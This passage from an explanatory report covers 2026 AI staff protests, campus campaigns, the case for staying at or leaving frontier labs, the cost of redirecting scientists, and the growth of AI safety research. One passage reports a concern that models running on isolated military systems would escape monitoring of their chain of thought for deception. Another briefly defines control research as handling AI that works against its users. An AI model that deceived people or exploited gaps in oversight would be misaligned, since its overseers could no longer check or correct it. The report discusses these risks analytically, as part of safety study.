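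The statements came about twelve weeks after Coxon resigned, and they partly resemble what the petitioners had asked for. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the best example. The petitioners were worried about automated AI development, and the wait briefly keeps a new model from helping to build the next one. A company that depends on scarce researchers also has good reason to listen when many of them are alarmed.

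But several other explanations fit the timing. Politicians had taken up the issue after Coxon's resignation, and the break-ins had embarrassed both companies, although Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If Marks is right that senior employees are the most worried, Anthropic's leaders may have wanted to slow down without being pushed. Staff pressure probably made the announcement easier to justify inside the company, but it would take an inside account like Turner's to show that it was decisive.

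The delay itself may achieve little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. This is probably partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. The forecast measures only lost time, though, and the delay could be worth more if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious weakness in its security.

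### Campus protests over AI

Students have continued to protest against their universities' links with the military, and AI has given them new targets. The University of Michigan, which gave up its Willow Run Laboratories in 1973, now plans to build a data centre nearby, in Ypsilanti Township, with the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. About 200 people attended a public meeting on 1 October 2026, according to World Socialist Web Site's *At town hall, students, workers denounce University of Michigan–Los Alamos nuclear weapons* (2026). The site campaigns against the project, and its article includes a statement by a socialist student group with these details:

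- The data centre would cost $1.25 billion, and Los Alamos would get 90 per cent of the computing power.
- The classified building would be nearly five times the size of the academic one.
- At an open house in January, someone asked Los Alamos's deputy director whether the centre would do nuclear weapons research. He answered, "The short answer is yes."

Steven Ceccio, the engineering professor who leads the project, said it would "strike the best balance" between the university's research and the community's interests.

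The opponents have local allies, which the protesters of 1969 mostly lacked. The students say that the centre could use a million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 75,000 homes, and that it would pay no property tax. Residents who support nuclear weapons could still object for these reasons. The university had not dropped the project by October. If it does, Los Alamos could build elsewhere, just as the government moved the ILLIAC IV computer from Illinois to California. But any large data centre needs land, power and water, so opponents at the next site could raise the same objections.

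Students at San Diego State University protested on 20 October to call on the California State University system to cancel its three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI, which was still in force (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). The contract is for a product, not research for OpenAI, so cancelling it would remove a customer without directly changing what OpenAI's researchers work on.

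In 2018 more than 100 engineering students at Stanford and other universities pledged not to work for technology companies that failed to reject military uses of their products. By 2026 the pledge would have ruled out most of the largest AI companies, but nobody seems to have checked how many signers kept it.

The table sets out what each protest asked for and what happened.

| Protest | People | Demand | What changed | Did it last? |
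|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands of Google staff | Cancel the project; never build warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and made a narrower promise about weapons | Google withdrew the promise in 2025 |
| Google's classified contract, 2026 | About 250, then 600, then 1,000 staff | Refuse the contract | DoD hesitated | Only for a few weeks |
| OpenAI's military contract, 2026 | Staff and customers; no total reported | Stronger limits on use | Altman apologised and promised to renegotiate parts | Unclear |
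| Google's ban on criticism, 2026 | DeepMind researchers | Remove the clause | Google eased new contracts and promised British staff not to enforce old ones | The old clause remains |
| Petition for a slowdown, July 2026 | More than 1,300 staff | Government tools to slow automated AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly because of the break-ins | OpenAI was training a stronger model by the end of August |
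| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | One person; two colleagues agreed publicly | Stop racing to superintelligence | Wide publicity, and perhaps some influence on Anthropic's delay | The delay was to last at least six weeks |
| Michigan's data centre, 2026 | About 200 at a public meeting | Cancel the project | Nothing by October | – |
| California's OpenAI contract, 2026 | Students; no total reported | Cancel the contract | Nothing by October | – |

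### Staying or leaving

Hassabis has made the best-known case for staying. He tried to give DeepMind a partly independent board, but Google refused. He concluded that a board probably would not do the right thing in a crisis, and that it was better to build trust with Google's leaders and keep a say in their decisions. He also argues that companies like Google must work with democratic governments so that authoritarian ones do not gain the advantage. His position also gets him heard on wider questions. He has proposed a standards body for AI within the US government, according to the commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*.

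Anthropic's staff have a similar reason to stay. If careful researchers leave, those who remain may build the same systems with fewer precautions. People who work on AI safety also need access to the most capable models, which only a few companies have. Insiders' warnings also carry particular weight. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was striking because he had good reason to defend the company.

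Turner argues that Hassabis's position at Google achieved very little. Hassabis was there when the company negotiated the April contract, which contains no binding limits on weapons or surveillance. His influence may have prevented something worse, but Turner thought the terms were already close to the worst he could imagine. Turner also argues that people who pledge not to support autonomous weapons and then stay after such a contract weaken every later promise they make, because the other side learns that they won't follow through.

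Classified work also weakens the safety argument for staying. Researchers can often detect deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. Turner expects the military to run Google's models on isolated computers where Google's staff cannot read these notes, and he doubts the military will have its own people trained to read them. He is partly guessing about a secret system, but if he is right, a researcher who stays at Google to make its AI safer could have no way to check it where a failure might do the most harm.

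Resigning also has clear limits. Mayrhofer, Turner, Kirsch and Liguori all left after Google had signed the contract, too late to influence the decision. Liguori still saw value in fighting from inside, but told Breese that the mental toll had become too great. Their resignations did not change the contract, but they let all four speak more freely, and Google's retreat over the gag clause shows that this can make it easier for the next person to do the same.

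Insiders had more influence when Google still had a decision to make. In 2018 staff protested while the company was deciding whether to renew Maven, and in March 2026 signatures from people who still worked at Google worried the Pentagon. Both groups could threaten to leave or to disrupt the work. A researcher who stays therefore has the most influence if managers know beforehand what would make the researcher leave. Turner thinks people who signed the 2018 weapons pledge and remain at Google should explain publicly how staying is consistent with it, admit they no longer hold to it, or resign.

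## Can money and training draw AI researchers to other work?

Money and training can draw AI researchers to other work, but established researchers are expensive to move. A study of American health grants suggests that persuading one scientist to make even a small change of research topic costs about $1 million a year. AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, has grown by training newcomers and attracting researchers from related subjects. Many of the trainees then join the frontier AI companies, and people in the field disagree about whether that is a success.

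### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose almost any subject in its open competitions, but it also invites applications on particular diseases, populations or methods. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data on these targeted calls from 2002 to 2009 to measure how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on. The more vocabulary a call shared with the summaries of a scientist's earlier papers, the closer Myers considered it to that scientist's own subject.

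Scientists were more likely to apply if the call was close to their work or offered more money. But a large sum also attracts rivals, which puts some people off, so a simple comparison makes scientists look less interested in money than they are. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, explains how the study dealt with this. It first estimated how many rivals each scientist could expect, then fitted an equation of this form:

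chance of applying = a + b × closeness + c × money on offer + d × expected rivals

Comparing *b* with *c* shows how much extra money makes up for a given loss of closeness. The elasticity in the study's title was about 0.1, so 10 per cent more money moves a scientist only about 1 per cent further from earlier work.

The abstract of a 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, illustrates such a move with a researcher who switches from developing a vaccine against one virus to developing one against another, using the same laboratory animal and approach. The draft's figures imply that a laboratory receiving about $330,000 a year would want about $1.3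 million a year to make the switch. Moving 100 such laboratories would cost an extra $100 million a year.

How close scientists were to a call mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 per cent closest had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

Targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for their extra cost. ACSH reported that many winners returned to their old subjects when the grants ended, but Myers reported in 2024 slides that the changes lasted.

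These costs help explain why the civilian programmes of the 1970s took over so little military research, and why MIT could not convert its missile laboratory without a wealthy civilian sponsor.

AI researchers may not need to change as much as biomedical scientists to switch subjects. A biomedical laboratory has animals, equipment and staff suited to one subject, whereas people who make AI models more capable and people who study how the models fail often use the same code and computers. Their main obstacle is more likely to be pay. Scientists give up some income for work they prefer. In a 2004 study described in Myers's slides, Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same person and found that employers who let their staff do science offered less. But no charity can match the shares that Anthropic's staff hold, so charities have to recruit people who already care about safety or who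 have not yet joined a company.

### How large is the safety field?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work. In 2022 the figures were about 300 and 100. The 2025 total is about a fifth of Anthropic's staff in late 2026.

The field has probably grown a good deal since then. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around January 2026, Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR AI, a non-profit, was doubling.

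Yearly funding is harder to add up, partly because companies pay their safety teams out of much larger research budgets. The largest charitable funder outside the companies is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Between 2019 and 2026, it was thanked in 120 safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, while the next charity, the Long-Term Future Fund, was thanked in ten. Much of the field outside the companies therefore seems to depend on one sponsor, as the early AI laboratories depended on ARPA.

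Kidd thinks the field has plenty of money but too few experienced people. He summed up what hiring managers tell him as "We find it extremely hard to hire." Fast-growing teams soon need recruits who can manage others, and at least one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them. This explains how employers can have unfilled posts while many people who have retrained for the field cannot find jobs in it.

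### Training and computing power

MATS, a non-profit based mainly in Berkeley and London, is the largest training programme. It pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher, often from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, for a 10- to 12-week research project. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and MATS made offers to about 120, or roughly one in 18. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a move to three cohorts a year. By August 2026 more than 630 people had taken part, and MATS was starting a residency of 6 to 24 months for longer projects.

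Kidd gave the fellows' median age as 27, and said that about 20 per cent had no bachelor's degree and 15 per cent already had a PhD. If moving established scientists is as expensive as Myers found, it makes sense to recruit people before they specialise.

Anthropic runs a competing program. The table compares its terms, as given in the University of Chicago's listing, *Anthropic Fellows Program*, with those in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* and on the MATS website for summer 2027.

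| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000, plus housing and meals | $12,000 |
| MATS, summer 2027 | About 12 weeks | $19,200, plus housing and meals | $24,000 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 | About $15,000 a month, or $60,000 |

MATS is doubling its computing budget within a year, though Anthropic's is still larger. These budgets let people outside the companies run experiments they could not otherwise afford. But if MATS takes 120 fellows in summer 2027, their computing will cost about $2.9 million in total, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic has committed to spend. Fellows can study small models, or larger ones that other people have trained, but cannot train a frontier model. Even Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and publicly available services.

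### How many trainees join the companies?

According to MATS's own figures, 75 per cent of the people who finished the programme before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and about one in ten has helped to found a safety start-up, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. But many of the people MATS selects would probably have found safety work anyway.

It is less clear how many alumni work at the frontier companies. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, from 2025, counted more than 200 alumni across a group of employers that includes both Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent bodies and Britain's AI Security Institute. The figures for Anthropic's own scheme are clearer. More than 40 per cent of fellows in earlier cohorts got a full-time offer from the company, according to Anthropic, and more than 35 per cent of past fellows later joined it to work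 on safety.

Few trainees openly switch to making AI more capable. In a 2024 survey of early MATS alumni, about 1 per cent said they worked on capabilities. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that two of the three who chose this answer were on pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom also worked on alignment, and the third was helping safety start-ups. MATS's career records have since shown about one person in capabilities for every eight in safety. Of about 650 people who had taken any of nine fellowships in AI safety and policy, around 30 worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams.

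### Influence, or more staff for the companies?

Supporters of these programmes can argue, as researchers who stay at the companies do, that safety work needs access to the most capable models. Kidd thinks most of the field's resources go into building AI systems that can do safety research faster than other systems make AI more capable, a plan that also needs this access.

Supporters also point out that safety is a much smaller field than capabilities, so each newcomer expands it by a larger percentage. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people work on capabilities and 600 on technical safety, and that a programme trains 100 people who split eight to one in favour of safety. Safety research would gain about 15 per cent more staff and capabilities research about 0.1 per cent. Even if half the trainees went into capabilities, safety would grow by about 8 per cent and capabilities by 0.5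 per cent.

This calculation assumes that safety research does not also make AI more capable. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* disputes this for work inside the companies. Methods for making a model behave as intended also make it easier to turn into a product, and research on a dangerous capability can give colleagues the idea of building it. Managers can move a safety researcher to other work, and a company that looks serious about safety more easily recruits idealistic people for its other work.

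The best evidence for this criticism is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, and it helped make chatbots such as ChatGPT useful enough to sell. But it also made models easier to direct, as safety researchers wanted, so the example does not settle whether the work was harmful overall.

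The argument that safety staff can influence companies from inside depends on whether companies act on what those staff tell them. The protests of 2026 give little sign that they do, unless staff pressure led to Anthropic's delay. A trainee who joins a company and never affects a decision may still produce useful research, but could often have done it at a university or non-profit without giving the company a recruit.

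### Where departing researchers go

People who leave a frontier company often join another one. According to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), the journalist Jacob Silverman wrote in the New York Times that most departing safety researchers do this, and he called their resignation letters "de facto cover letters". Jan Leike, for example, went from leading a safety team at OpenAI to helping lead one at Anthropic. Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI in 2021 after a dispute with its executives. They said they would put safety first, and their company is now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

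Silverman's criticism is fair to a researcher who wants to slow the whole industry, but less fair to someone who objects to a single company's conduct. Intelligibberish also notes that most of the people who spoke out gave up a lot of money to do so.

Some researchers have left the industry to examine it from outside. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, left in 2021 to start a non-profit research centre. Its testing team became METR, an independent body that measures what frontier models can do. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and started the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that later assessed Anthropic's delay. Miles Brundage, who also left OpenAI in 2024, founded an institute to promote independent audits of AI companies. David Duvenaud returned to his professorship at the University of Toronto after leading a safety team at Anthropic.

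These organisations can publish findings that a company might prefer to keep quiet. But outside testers usually need the company's permission to examine a model before its release, so they have an incentive to stay on good terms with it.

### Safety's share of AI research

Safety research has grown much faster than the rest of the field. The table shows its share of the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the totals depend on how it separated safety from neighbouring subjects such as fairness.

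| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3 per cent |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0 per cent |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2 per cent |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1 per cent |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3 per cent |

Between 2024 and 2025 the number of safety papers doubled, while the total grew by 38 per cent.

Training programmes and safety charities account for only part of this growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text was available. The count misses some links, but most of the new authors seem to have come to the subject without funding from the field itself.

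They mostly chose topics close to ordinary machine learning. Over the whole period, 657 papers were about interpretability, which tries to explain how models work inside, and 457 were about alignment training. Only nine were about control, or how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users. Control is a newer topic and its researchers often publish elsewhere, but Myers's results would predict this pattern, since scientists move most readily to subjects near their own. Some authors may just have started describing their existing work as safety research.

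The conferences also show only published research. The frontier companies keep secret much of their work on making models more capable, so safety's share of all AI research is probably well below 8 per cent.
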